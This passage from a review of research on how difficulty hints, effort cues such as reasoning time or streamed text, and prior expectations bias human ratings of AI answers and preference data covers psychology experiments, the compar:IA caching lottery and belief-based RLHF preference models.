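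The third study removed this possibility by assigning the difficulty at random. Online participants looked at six contestants who had each guessed the weights of ten people from photographs, and picked the three they thought would do best in another round. A guess counted as right if it was within 30 pounds of the true weight for three of the contestants, and within 4 pounds for the other three. Participants knew both limits and that the researchers had assigned them at random. They could see every guess beside the true weight, with right answers in green and wrong ones in red. In the next round, every contestant had to be within 10 pounds, and participants earned a ticket in a $50 lottery for each right answer by a contestant they had picked.

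The 156 participants chose 81% of their contestants from the leniently marked group. Prior knowledge about colleges or airports cannot explain this, because the marking limit was random and therefore unrelated to ability. The participants seem to have counted the green answers.

Counting correct answers was also quick, and it worked almost as well. The contestants participants chose averaged 3.56 correct answers out of 10 in the second round, compared with 3.67 for the three whose guesses had been most accurate. To choose better, a participant would have had to work through sixty guesses for a slightly better chance in a small lottery. Swift and colleagues accept that people with more time and motivation might judge the contestants properly, and suggest that neglecting difficulty is a default rather than a fixed limit.

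The researchers also examined real applications to four business schools. Applicants from colleges with lenient grading were more likely to be admitted in all seven of their statistical models, but in two of them the effect was small enough to be due to chance. The models include an adjustment for the quality of the college. If that adjustment is imperfect, the remaining effect could still come from the business schools' sensible preference for good colleges.

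Examiners who set grade boundaries face a similar problem, because they must decide what counts as the same standard on an easy paper and a hard one. Good and Cresswell (1988), in *Grade awarding judgements in differentiated examinations*, found that more candidates reached each boundary on the easy components of an exam than on the harder ones, apparently because examiners had not lowered the boundaries enough on the harder ones. *Does comparative judgement of scripts*, published by Cambridge Assessment, raises the same concern about examiners who compare two scripts directly: a high score on an easy paper may impress them more than an equivalent lower score on a hard one. Those scripts come from different papers, whereas the two AI answers in a preference pair share a prompt, so failing to allow for difficulty would distort comparisons between prompts more than the choice within a pair.

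### Allowances in essay marking

Essay markers have more freedom to make allowances than judges who count errors or flights. The best-known result comes from Hamp-Lyons and Mathias (1994), who asked experts how difficult various essay prompts were and compared their answers with the marks. Coniam and Babatsi (2021) report in *Task equivalence in LanguageCert IESOL writing tests* that essays on the prompts the experts considered difficult got higher marks on average than essays on the easy ones. The difficult prompts asked for an argument on an impersonal topic, and the easy ones for an explanation of something personal.

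Markers' sympathy for candidates facing a hard prompt could explain this result, but there are other possible explanations. The same writer may use more complex sentences when arguing about public policy than when describing a holiday. Stronger writers may prefer such topics when they have a choice. Or the experts may have been wrong about which prompts were hard. The marks alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations, because every prompt produced different essays.

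In a Greek examination of English, markers' beliefs about difficulty made no visible difference to the marks. Oikonomidou and Dendrinos (2010), in *Script Assessment and Writing Task Difficulty*, asked experienced markers which writing tasks were hardest for candidates. Many named mediation, in which candidates pass on in English what they have read in a Greek text. Yet average marks for mediation and ordinary writing tasks hardly differed. If the two tasks were equally hard, making allowances for mediation should have raised its marks, so the similar marks suggest that markers made none. Candidates at two of the levels tested did not find mediation harder, which supports this reading. But if mediation was harder, as the markers believed, they may have made allowances that offset the difficulty. The markers also had detailed criteria and regular training, and two of them marked each script,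 which left less room for sympathy to affect the marks.

Evidence from medical schools is inconsistent. Doctors watch students examine real patients and rate the students' performance on a form called the mini-CEX. *The influence of students' prior clinical skills and context characteristics on mini-CEX* found that task complexity had a rather large influence on scores, while *Examining the nature of feedback within the Mini Clinical Evaluation Exercise (Mini-CEX)* found no relation between case complexity and ratings. Both describe ratings bunched near the top of the scale, which makes an allowance for difficulty hard to detect because a student who already has nearly full marks cannot gain much from it.

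### When the marker expects good or bad work

A rater who reads "most experts fail this" also forms an expectation about the answer, and expectations alone can change marks. Chase (1979), in *The Impact of Achievement Expectations and Handwriting Quality on Scoring Essay Tests*, gave markers information about the past achievement of invented students, then had them mark essays with identical content in good or bad handwriting. Wolfe, Bolton and colleagues (1993), in *A Comparison of Word-Processed and Handwritten Essays From a Standardized Writing Assessment*, report that Chase's markers gave higher marks if they expected good work than if they expected poor work, especially when the handwriting was bad.

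This is assimilation towards the expected quality. It is better evidence for a causal effect than anything from gymnastics or essay prompts, because the content of the essays stayed the same. However, it concerns the writer's ability rather than the difficulty of the task.

High expectations might also make markers stricter. In one experiment that Wolfe and colleagues describe, researchers typed out 300 handwritten essays word for word, and the typed copies scored 0.3 points lower on a six-point scale. Markers said they expected more of typed work and felt more sympathy for people who wrote by hand. If those expectations lowered the scores, that would be a contrast effect, in which the same essay falls short of a higher standard. But the scores may also have dropped because typed essays look shorter and their errors are easier to see.

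Wolfe and colleagues' own experiment weakens the explanation that markers are stricter with typed essays because they expect more of them. The researchers transcribed 157 essays, typing the handwritten ones and handwriting the typed ones. Both sets of copies scored about a quarter of a point lower than the originals. If the explanation were right, the essays changed from type to handwriting should have gained marks. So there is reasonable evidence that low expectations can lower a mark when the work is hard to read, but only weak evidence that they lead to leniency.

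### How a rater might mark the balloon answers

A rater who knows the physics can see that Answer B's 78 degrees is wrong and has little need to rely on expectations, so the hint can matter mainly by prompting the rater to allow for the problem's difficulty. But raters can't tell from "most experts fail this" how large that allowance should be. The admissions staff had the college average on the same scale as the applicant's grade, along with a sentence stating the difference, and they still corrected only partly for it. In the weight-guessing game, where the correction took more work, most participants hardly made one. A verbal hint will therefore probably leave Answer B at 3 or a little above, unless the guidelines tell raters to give credit for a good attempt at a hard problem.

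For difficulty to spill over into the mark, the rater would need to see something to admire. Execution judges watch the difficult move itself, whereas a hint above a question adds nothing impressive to either answer. The hint could still change how the answers look. Once the rater believes that experts struggle with the question, Answer B's several paragraphs on air pressure may seem more of an achievement, while Answer A offers only a direction and a number. The same hint, printed above both answers, could then raise B's rating more than A's.

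A rater who cannot check the physics is in a similar position to someone grading an essay in bad handwriting. If Chase's result carries over, this rater will rely on expectations, and "most experts fail this" makes a wrong answer seem likely. Answer A's rating could fall the most, because it gives 12 degrees with almost no explanation. Answer B's might fall less, because the rater can at least follow the part about air pressure, which is correct.

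If the raters read "this is routine", the one who knows the physics is likely to mark the upside-down fraction more harshly, perhaps lowering Answer B to 2. The rater who cannot check the angle may accept the 78 degrees.

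## Do signs of effort raise the rating of a response?

The response-level hint "This model reasoned for four minutes", printed beside Answer B, contains no information about the physics. It may still raise Answer B's rating, because people often treat hard work as a sign of good work. Psychologists call this rule of thumb the effort heuristic.

### Poems, paintings and working hours

The best-known experiments on this rule are in *The effort heuristic* (Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues, 2004). Participants all read the same poem, but some were told that the poet had spent 4 hours on it and others that it had taken 18. Those told 18 hours rated the poem higher and thought a poetry magazine would pay more for it.

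In another experiment, people rated two paintings by the same artist and then compared them directly. Half read that the first painting had taken 4 hours and the second 26, and the other half read the reverse. People tended to prefer whichever painting they thought had taken longer. Self-described art experts relied on the stated hours about as much as novices did, although people who feel they know a subject are harder to anchor. But art experts can't prove that a painting is good the way a rater who knows the physics can prove that 78 degrees is wrong.

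Kruger and colleagues also varied how well people could see what they were judging. Participants rated a piece of medieval armour from either a sharp or a blurred picture, and the armour had supposedly taken the blacksmith either 15 or 110 hours. The stated hours influenced ratings more when the picture was blurred. By the same logic, the line about four minutes should sway raters who cannot check the angle more than raters who can.

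The paintings result has replicated better than the poem result. *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited* (Ziano, Yeung and colleagues, 2023) repeated both experiments with online participants. Participants again preferred the painting with the longer stated working time, but the hours stated for the poem did not have the expected effect. A revised poem experiment on a different platform gave mixed results. The difference may be that people judging the paintings had two working times to compare, while people judging the poem had to decide whether 18 hours is a lot. If so, an effort label will matter more when raters see two responses side by side than when they score one alone.

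### When effort counts against the work

People can also take long hours as a sign that the maker lacked talent. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) told some participants that good art takes effort and others that it takes talent. In a second experiment, they told participants neither and varied only whether they judged the artist's talent or the work's quality first. More effort raised quality ratings only when participants had reason to think that good art takes effort.

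Effort can even lower a rating. *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is about everyday, non-professional creativity, which psychologists call "little-c". In three experiments, undergraduates rated the creativity of 20 drawings from an earlier test, and they gave lower ratings when they read that a drawing had taken a lot of effort. The researchers suggest that people admire effort in a professional but think less of an amateur for it.

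It is unclear whether raters treat a language model more like the professional or the amateur. Chen and colleagues, whose study of the French voting site compar:IA is the best field evidence on this question, cite 2020 experiments in which people trusted slow algorithmic predictions less than fast ones. Participants thought prediction should be easy for an algorithm, so they gave it no credit for taking longer. Art may be different. The review *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* considers whether telling people about the time and effort involved could reduce their dislike of AI art, since they may assume that AI works quickly. *Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 70 university students in which signs of effort, such as process videos, improved opinions of AI-made work too, although 73% of the students would still pay more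 for human work. The survey is small and relies on what students said would influence them.

Chen and colleagues also mention a finding that people prefer an amount of thinking that suits the difficulty of the decision. This suggests that a hint about difficulty in the prompt could change how raters interpret signs of effort in the response. Four minutes of reasoning may look careful if the prompt includes the line "most experts fail this", but clumsy if it includes "this is routine". No experiment on AI raters appears to have combined the two kinds of hint.

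### Work that people can watch

People using a website or chatbot rarely read a statement about effort, but they often see something that looks like work. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) built simulated travel and dating sites and compared instant results with identical results that followed a display of the search, such as a list of the airlines being checked. People valued the service more when they had watched the display, and could prefer the slower site to the instant one. Buell and Norton called this the labour illusion.

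The display mattered more than the amount of work the service did. According to Chen and colleagues' account of the experiments, people valued the service no more when it had actually searched more sites. They tended to value it less as the wait rose from 10 to 60 seconds, with or without the display.

### The lottery on compar:IA

A chatbot's answer can itself show work being done, because the text appears as the model writes it. compar:IA accidentally created a test of whether this affects votes. To save money, the site began storing recent answers to visitors' opening prompts in March 2026. When someone typed a prompt that a model had already answered, the server randomly either requested a new answer from that model or reused a stored one.

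The site's developers meant stored answers to appear gradually, as fresh ones did, but a server bug cut the pauses short. A typical stored answer appeared in full in 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a typical fresh answer to the same prompts. Visitors therefore often saw one answer appear almost instantly while the one beside it was still appearing.

Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, using 1,005 votes that picked a winner. Appearing at once lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 17 to 34 points). Stored answers won 22% of the time against fresh ones.

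This penalty was not due to stored answers being worse. The win rates of 57% and 29% mentioned earlier come from 265 texts that visitors voted on in both forms. The server did not randomise this second comparison in the same way, but the wording was the same in both forms, and the result is close to the lottery's.

Voters could also tick labels to explain their choice. The table shows how often they applied each label to answers that appeared all at once, minus how often they applied it to answers that appeared gradually, in percentage points.

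| Label | Answers to the same prompt | Identical text |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | −21.0 | −23.2 |
| Useful | −6.3 | −9.1 |
| Superficial | +12.7 | +12.2 |
| Incorrect | +8.0 | +7.0 |

All of these differences are too large to attribute to chance, except the one for "useful" among answers to the same prompt. Voters criticised the content even though it had not changed. They may have chosen the labels to justify a preference they already had, so the table does not prove that they believed the facts were wrong. But it suggests that effort cues may also influence a separate score for correctness, much as difficulty may influence gymnasts' execution scores.

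Some of the penalty came from the comparison with the other answer. Visitors could give a single answer a thumbs-up, and did so 5.6% of the time when both answers were fresh. For a stored answer, which appeared instantly, the rate was 3.0 percentage points lower beside a fresh answer and 1.4 points lower beside another stored one. A cue may therefore lower pointwise ratings even when both responses share it, and if only one response has it, it can also change the vote and so affect the reward model.

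The lottery covered only repeated prompts, many of them short questions such as the capital of France. Ten prompts accounted for 62% of the answers that could have come from the store. Visitors judged text that arrived in different ways, but the experiment did not vary any message about how hard the question was or how long the model had worked.

### Slower writing earned no extra votes

If voters took a longer wait as a sign of more effort and rewarded it, answers that appeared more slowly should have won more often. This is hard to test because slow answers also tend to be longer, and some come from reasoning models that may write better answers. Chen and colleagues therefore measured how slowly each answer arrived relative to the norm for that model and length. They then used days when a model's provider was busy, which slowed its answers to all users regardless of what they had asked.

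Across 80,205 votes, these delays had no detectable benefit. When the time taken doubled, the win rate changed by between -5.4 and +1.4 points (95% confidence interval), so any gain must be small. Answers twice as long won about 10 points more often, although they may also have been better.

Doubling the wait did make visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a follow-up question, from a base of 23%. Some voters may have rewarded a slow answer for seeming thoughtful while others punished it for wasting their time, so that the two effects cancelled out. The data can show only the net result.

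### Effort or easier reading?

Ease of reading, rather than effort, may instead explain the compar:IA result. Text that appears gradually at a comfortable pace may be easier to follow than a block that appears all at once, which readers may skim. *Relative Processing Fluency* (Wänke and Hansen, 2015) reviews evidence that people like things more when they are easy to process, and are more likely to believe statements that feel easy to take in. The effect on belief could explain why voters called the same text "incorrect" more often when it appeared all at once.

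An experiment on AI writing tools supports this explanation. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed 297 people short AI-written passages, each randomly assigned one of five display styles: normal order at 160, 600 or 6,000 words per minute, or backwards or random order at 600 words per minute. Because the speeds were unrelated to the texts, the researchers predicted no difference in judged quality.

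The way the text appeared had a small effect on quality ratings, accounting for about 2% of their variation, compared with 19% of the variation in reading comfort ratings. People rated 600 words per minute highest on both. If slower writing looked like harder work and people rewarded it, 160 words per minute should have come first for quality. Some of the variation also comes from the backwards and random displays, which got the lowest ratings and aren't used by any normal chatbot.

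Still, a few participants thought about effort. One said that the slow version gave the illusion that the computer was using more power and that its answer was therefore more accurate. Easier reading does not always lead to more favourable judgements either. *The "Instrumentality" Heuristic* reports three experiments in which people pursuing a goal could come to prefer options that felt effortful, because they associated effort with progress.

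The compar:IA votes fit both explanations. The penalty was about 19 points for answers under 300 characters and 48 points for answers over 1,500, though the trend with length is statistically uncertain. Longer answers may be penalized more because a long block of text is harder to take in than a single line, or because a long essay that appears in a third of a second looks as if less work went into it.

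Chen and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of perceived effort from that of easier reading with their data. They propose an experiment in which all readers see the same answer appear on the same schedule, but half are told that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model did. If knowing this weakens the effect without changing how comfortable the answer is to read, perceived effort is probably responsible.

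A difficulty hint such as "This model reasoned for four minutes" does not make Answer B any easier to read. If easier reading explains the whole compar:IA effect, a written hint would reproduce none of the 25.8 points. It might reproduce some of them if perceived effort explains the effect, although reading about work could affect people less than watching it appear to happen.

### Pauses and thinking panels

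A pause before the answer begins doesn't make the text easier to read, so it is a better test of perceived effort. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people a chatbot for writing help or advice, and randomly assigned each person a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first word of every answer. The text then always arrived at the same speed.

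On a seven-point scale, people rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 after a 2-second delay, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. The longer delays added about a third of a standard deviation. Usefulness ratings were also higher after 9 seconds than after 2 (6.44 against 6.19), but this result is less certain because Tan and colleagues tested seven ratings, and one of them could easily differ this much by chance. They found no detectable effect on clarity, relevance, understanding of the task, trust, or whether the answers met expectations.

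The delay affected ratings of thoughtfulness most, probably because that rating is the closest to a question about effort. People interpreted the delay differently. Of the 140 who said they had noticed one, about 31% thought the AI was thinking or processing, about 45% said the delay had made little or no difference to them, and 14% suspected a technical problem.

Many chatbots also fill the pause before a reply with text about what the model is supposedly thinking. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had 234 people ask a chatbot for help with a bad habit and a difficult feeling. For five seconds before each reply, some of them saw a panel stating that the chatbot aimed to give expert guidance or emotional support. The panel did not show any actual reasoning, and the chatbot followed the same instructions in every group.

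People who saw the panel about expertise rated the chatbot's understanding and trustworthiness at 71.6 out of 100, compared with 61.7 among those who saw no panel, or just under 0.4 standard deviations higher. They also rated its competence slightly higher (5.58 against 5.19 out of 7), though this could be due to chance. The group without a panel also had no five-second wait, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the pause from the effect of the words.

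The panel sometimes backfired. Several people said it made them expect a more sophisticated or personal reply than they got, and one complained that "the effort displayed did not match the outcome". The same contrast between expectation and result may affect ratings. A rater who reads that a model worked for four minutes and then finds an upside-down fraction in Answer B may give the answer a lower mark than they would have without the label.

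Showing people an AI's actual reasoning can also influence them. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people decide whether to hire invented candidates, first alone and then with an AI recommendation. In the later rounds, participants also saw a rating of each candidate's personality, which they knew the AI did not have. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw only a spinner with the words "AI is thinking", 81.3% when they also saw a short piece of its reasoning, and 81.7% when they saw a long one.

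All three groups had a sign that the AI was thinking, so the increase in agreement came from the visible reasoning. But people may have agreed more because the arguments in the reasoning persuaded them, and agreeing with a recommendation is different from rating its quality. The result is still a reason for caution in rating projects, because participants who saw the reasoning gained less from their extra information, even though they knew the AI lacked it.

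In several of these studies, a cue had an effect, but increasing its amount added little or nothing. A twenty-second delay raised ratings of thoughtfulness no more than a nine-second delay, long reasoning had hardly more effect than short reasoning, and slower unfolding had no detectable effect. If a written label works the same way, "reasoned for four minutes" would have nearly the same effect as "reasoned for two minutes" when only one answer has a label. If both answers had a time, raters could compare the times as Kruger's participants compared the paintings, and the longer time might then raise the rating more.

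### When judging feels easy

Raters may notice their own difficulty in judging more directly than any other kind of difficulty. *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?* (O'Connor and Cheema, 2018) found that ratings rise as people gain practice, apparently because rating starts to feel easier and people attribute that ease to what they are rating.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Ratings Rise Over Time Because They Feel Easier to Make* describes a study in which 168 students read and rated one short story a day until they had rated ten. The order was random, so the later stories were no better on average, yet students tended to rate each story higher than the one before. They said rating had become easier, quicker and more enjoyable, but did not think they had become more generous. The growing enjoyment alone could have raised the ratings, although an online experiment also linked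 the rise to how easy rating felt.

O'Connor and Cheema found the same trend in 5,511 scores from three judges over 20 seasons of a television dance contest, and in grades from 991 university course sections. The effect was small each time, but average grades rose from a B+ to an A− over about 20 repetitions of a course.

This could distort comparisons between easy and hard prompts. If a project makes its prompts harder as its models improve, as Meta did, and keeps the same raters, those raters will have had the most practice when they rate responses to the hardest prompts. Practice could raise their ratings, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that the raters were being more lenient because the prompts were harder.

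If people rate an answer higher because it is easy to judge, they may also rate one lower because it is hard to judge. A label such as "raters find this pair difficult" could then raise the ratings by giving raters another explanation for the difficulty. This is an inference, since O'Connor and Cheema studied practice, not labels. If both ratings rose equally, the pairwise vote on the balloon answers would not change. But any credit for ease would go mostly to Answer A, because a rater who knows the formula can check its single number in seconds, while Answer B requires reading several paragraphs.

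## What has been measured on people who rate AI outputs

Five searches of the preprint server arXiv in December 2026 found no study that randomly assigned preference raters to see a difficulty hint. The searches did not cover PubMed, the news or the wider web, so one may exist in a psychology journal or on a company's website.

In one experiment, *Revelation of Task Difficulty in AI-aided Education* (2022), crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks) solved matchstick riddles, and one of the two versions of the task displayed each riddle's difficulty above it. But the workers never rated anyone else's answers.

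For some other rating conditions, researchers have only proposed tests. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful or distressing work changes what raters prefer. It contains five testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no measurements. Researchers have measured how raters respond to other cues, such as claims about the AI's ability, numbers on the form and the wording of the question.

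### What people believe about the model

The closest test of how expectations affect opinions of an AI varied what people were told about the model, not the task. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people work with one of six language models on three tasks: recreating a picture, writing a message to apply for a sales job, and inventing funny acronyms. Beforehand, each person saw a page giving a model's name, release year, and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of the participants. For another third, it described a more capable model from the same family, so someone using GPT-3.5 might think it was GPT-5. For the rest, it described a less capable model.

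Before typing anything, people who had read the flattering description rated their model's usefulness and ease of use at 4.21 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.96 among people who had read the unflattering one (d = 0.43). Their average ratings of the model's intelligence were 5.46 and 4.79 out of 7, respectively (d = 0.66). These initial gaps show little more than that participants believed what they had read. After three tasks, the gap was smaller but still present.

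The oversold group had the higher opinion of its models, which is surprising because those models were weaker overall. A model could be oversold only if its family included a better one, so two thirds of the oversold group used the weakest model and nobody used the strongest. In the undersold group, two thirds used the strongest model and nobody used the weakest.

The description did not affect the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model's true capability. The quality of the work also did not predict how people's opinions changed. Opinions improved more among people who felt the model had met their expectations and among those who had become more confident in working with it. These are all self-reports from one session, so differences in participants' moods could produce the same correlations.

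The experiment by Morabito and colleagues does not support their broad conclusion that the preference data behind public leaderboards measure expectations at least as much as they measure the model. Participants gave an overall opinion of one named model, whereas users of a site like compar:IA compare two responses and see the models' names only after voting. Participants also judged different text, because the description of the model changed how they used it. In the acronym task, the oversold group sent more and shorter messages and submitted acronyms closer to the model's own wording.

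A driving study comes closer to preference rating. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to help improve a simulated self-driving car by comparing 15 pairs of videos. Both videos in a pair showed legal driving along the same route. In one, the car saved time in ways that could end badly if it made a small mistake, and in the other it drove more cautiously. Before the comparisons, one group watched the car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither.

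People who had seen the crash leaned more towards cautious driving than people who had seen the safe overtaking (p = 0.015, Cliff's delta = 0.31). This delta means that if one person is drawn at random from each group, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. But neither group differed reliably from people who had watched no video, which is the more relevant comparison for a single hint.

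The analysis also leaves out a lot of data. Of the 259 participants, 146 passed the checks, and the researchers randomly dropped eight of them to get three groups of 46. They then used only the answers given with extremely high confidence. This filter could have enlarged the difference between the groups, because someone who has just watched a crash may feel surer about choosing the cautious car and less sure about choosing the fast one.

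Despite these weaknesses, the result matters for prompt-level hints. The crash video did not favour either clip in a pair, but it could still change people's choices because the clips differed in riskiness and the crash made riskiness seem more important. A cue shared by both options can therefore shift the preference between them without directly making either look better.

### How much a mistaken belief can cost

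Dandekar and colleagues also propose a formula for how such beliefs affect preferences when an agent, such as the car, takes one action after another. The advantage of an action is how much more total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now instead of behaving as it usually does. This depends on what the agent does next, since a short cut along a cliff suits a skilful driver but not a clumsy one. Raters do not know what the agent will do next, so they have to rely on their beliefs about its ability.

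Let S(1) and S(2) be the total advantages of the actions in two clips, worked out from the rater's belief and with later actions counting slightly less. In the belief-based preference model,

P(clip 1 beats clip 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (S(1) − S(2))))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with believed advantages in place of scores. The number α describes how closely the rater's choices follow those advantages.

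A mistaken belief can lead to preferences that train a worse agent. Dandekar and colleagues compare the rater with an ideal one, whose beliefs lead to the best agent that training on those clips could produce. If the rater's estimate of one action's value is wrong by δ, the trained agent's expected total reward falls by at most

δ / (1 − γ)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. With γ = 0.9, the agent can lose up to 10 points from an error of 1 point, because it may repeat the bad choice many times.

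The proof covers a simple case in which each clip shows a single action, the rater's choices contain no noise, and the agent learns a separate choice for every situation. When a rater misjudges several actions, Dandekar and colleagues put the largest error into the same formula. This works if the errors concern different situations, but errors in the same situation can add up. For example, a rater who undervalues the best action by 1 point and overvalues a bad one by 1 point may prefer the bad one even when it is almost 2 points worse.

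The researchers also simulated raters on a small grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The agent moved at random some of the time, and each simulated rater assumed a rate at which this happened. When the agent never moved at random, a rater who knew this produced an agent with an average return of 7.92, while a rater who thought it moved at random half the time produced one with 3.47. When the agent did move at random half the time, the correct belief gave −7.36. Assuming no random moves gave −8.45, because that agent learned to walk too close to the cliffs. The correct belief gave the best result at three of the four rates of random movement. The exception was when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, where assuming no random moves gave 3.11 and the correct belief gave 1.47.

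For the balloon question, this theory predicts no effect. The task ends when the model answers, so there are no later actions for its ability to affect. The difference in advantage is therefore the difference in quality between the two answers, whatever the rater believes about the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) make the related point in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that most training of language models involves single-step decisions, where competing theories of preference give the same predictions. Beliefs about ability should matter more when raters judge an AI agent partway through a long task and have to guess whether it can finish a risky plan. If these beliefs also matter for a single answer, it must be for another reason, such as making the rater suspicious of an unexplained 12 degrees.

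### When the AI has just been right or wrong

Seeing an AI make mistakes does not always change how people judge its later work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. The researchers had actually written the figures themselves. The first three were all correct for about half of the participants and all wrong for the others. Everyone then checked the same seven additional figures, and the two groups accepted and rejected them at almost the same rates.

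This may differ from the driving result because the correct figure was usually in the table, directly below the suggestion. Participants could check each suggestion, but nobody could check what the car would do after the clip ended. Participants may also have missed some of the early errors, which then could not have lowered their opinion of the AI. Some errors were much harder to spot than others. Participants correctly handled 82% of suggestions with a mistyped figure, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules.

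People's existing opinions seemed to matter more than the three examples. Some participants had answered questions about AI and automation a week earlier, and the more sceptical ones caught more errors. This is a correlation, so the sceptics may have been more careful people in general.

The experiment also varied how much work it took to reject a suggestion. Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure for each one they rejected, and they rejected fewer suggestions as a result. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. If a rating form similarly requires raters to justify low marks but not high ones, they may avoid low marks most on hard questions, where a justification takes the most work. That pattern could easily be mistaken for an effect of difficulty itself.

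Every participant saw a suggested figure, so the experiment cannot show whether people's own readings of the table would have been different without one.

### A reference worth 100 points

In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam and Shaikh (2020) asked 77 crowd workers to score chatbot replies for readability and coherence. Some workers scored the replies against a reference worth 100 points, which gave them a number to start from, and the others had no reference. The chatbots had learned from Reddit conversations and were far weaker than current models.

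Forty workers scored both qualities on the same screen. Those with the reference gave readability an average of 83.1, and those without it gave 65.0. For coherence, the averages were 62.7 and 52.9. The results were similar but slightly weaker when each question had its own screen. Santhanam and Shaikh report no standard deviations, so these gaps can't be compared with the standardised effects in other anchoring experiments.

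The gaps could come from scale distortion, in which raters give different numbers to the same opinion, so they do not show that the reference improved anyone's opinion of the replies. The study used magnitude estimation, in which raters express how good something is as a number, normally in proportion to a reference. Without a reference, each worker has to invent a scale, and one person's 65 may mean the same as another's 83. A third group, given the same reference with a value of 50 points, would have helped to separate the effect of the number from the effect of having a reference at all.

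People who took more time still seemed to be influenced by the anchor. Among the slower workers in the group that answered both questions together, the average score was 72.4 with the reference and 39.7 without it. But this comparison involves few people, and the reference made the task take longer, so the slower workers in the two conditions may not have been alike.

Earlier research had found that raters agreed more when they had a reference. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect that anchoring is part of the reason. If everyone's scores move towards the same number, agreement rises even if nobody's judgement has improved. A team that tested a difficulty label by checking whether raters agreed more could mistake anchoring for better judgement.

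### Changing what the form shows and asks

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to influence people's preferences. Their participants learned a game in which a vehicle crosses a grid to reach a destination, losing points for moving and gaining points for collecting coins and arriving. They then compared pairs of short paths. Two ways to compare paths are partial return, which is the number of points the vehicle collected, and regret, which is how far its decisions fell short of the best possible ones. A vehicle that collects coins while driving away from its destination can earn more points than another and still have made bad decisions.

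In the first experiment, the researchers showed one group the points for each path on screen and another group the regret, without telling participants to use these figures. In the second, they taught people one of the two rules and had them practise it. In the third, they changed only the question. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?", while the others read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table shows whether each change reliably moved preferences towards the intended rule, compared with a control group.

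| What the researchers changed | People per group | Towards points collected | Towards good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures shown beside each path | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in the rule | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in the rule, then a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Wording of the question | 9 | Yes | No |

Changing the question had a small effect, and its direction was not easy to predict. In a follow-up, the researchers added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place, and asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider where the vehicle ended up, including its luck in the tunnels, but the only reliable shift was towards considering the quality of its decisions.

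With nine or ten people per group, one unusual person could strongly affect a group's results. The statistical tests also treated every comparison as a separate observation, although each participant made about 50 of them. This makes the results for training and wording look more certain than they are. The first experiment had more people, but it showed them accurate figures about each path, which gave them a good reason to prefer one.

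Still, people used a number on the screen without being told to, so a project should not assume that raters will ignore a difficulty tag its guidelines never mention. The tag's effect may also depend on the question on the form. "Better immediate outcomes" directs attention to the result, while "better decision-making" directs it to whoever produced the result. Difficulty is more relevant to judging the producer, so a hint may have a larger effect if the form asks which model did better than if it asks which answer is better.

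### Small changes to the prompt

Ghafouri and colleagues, who doubt that preference labels always record real preferences, tested whether rewording a prompt changes how people rate it. In their survey, 15 people rated two pairs of prompts from 1 to 100, with each pair making the same request in different words. The average rating differed by 17.7 points between the two versions, but the difference was statistically reliable for only one pair.

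This figure is very weak evidence, because the sample is tiny and the figure is hard to reconcile with another result from the same survey. Only about 13% of participants, or two people, changed a rating by 15 points or more. If the other thirteen had each moved by 5 points in the same direction, those two would have had to move by about 100 points each to produce this figure, which is more than the scale allows. The survey also changed the prompts themselves, whereas a difficulty hint is added beside an unchanged prompt.

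A larger, more useful dataset in the same paper contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Two of the prompts asked in different words how to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses. Their average ratings were almost identical (48.2 and 49.3), but 22% of the people who rated both gave them scores more than 30 points apart. Two prompts about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems had averages of 79.6 and 64.7.

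Individual ratings of the app prompts varied a lot while the average stayed the same. With enough raters, such changes cancel out. The reactor prompts are more worrying because the average moved by 15 points, though raters may have seen a real difference between "ignoring alarms" and suppressing an automatic shutdown. A difficulty hint would cause a similar problem if it moved most raters in the same direction.

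Some of the variation is unrelated to wording. In another dataset, one person rated the same exchange on three occasions and gave it 10, 50 and 100. In the exchange, a user says "Hello" and the AI offers to help. An experiment on difficulty hints therefore needs a control group or repeated ratings without a hint, to separate the hint's effect from this inconsistency.

### The item before

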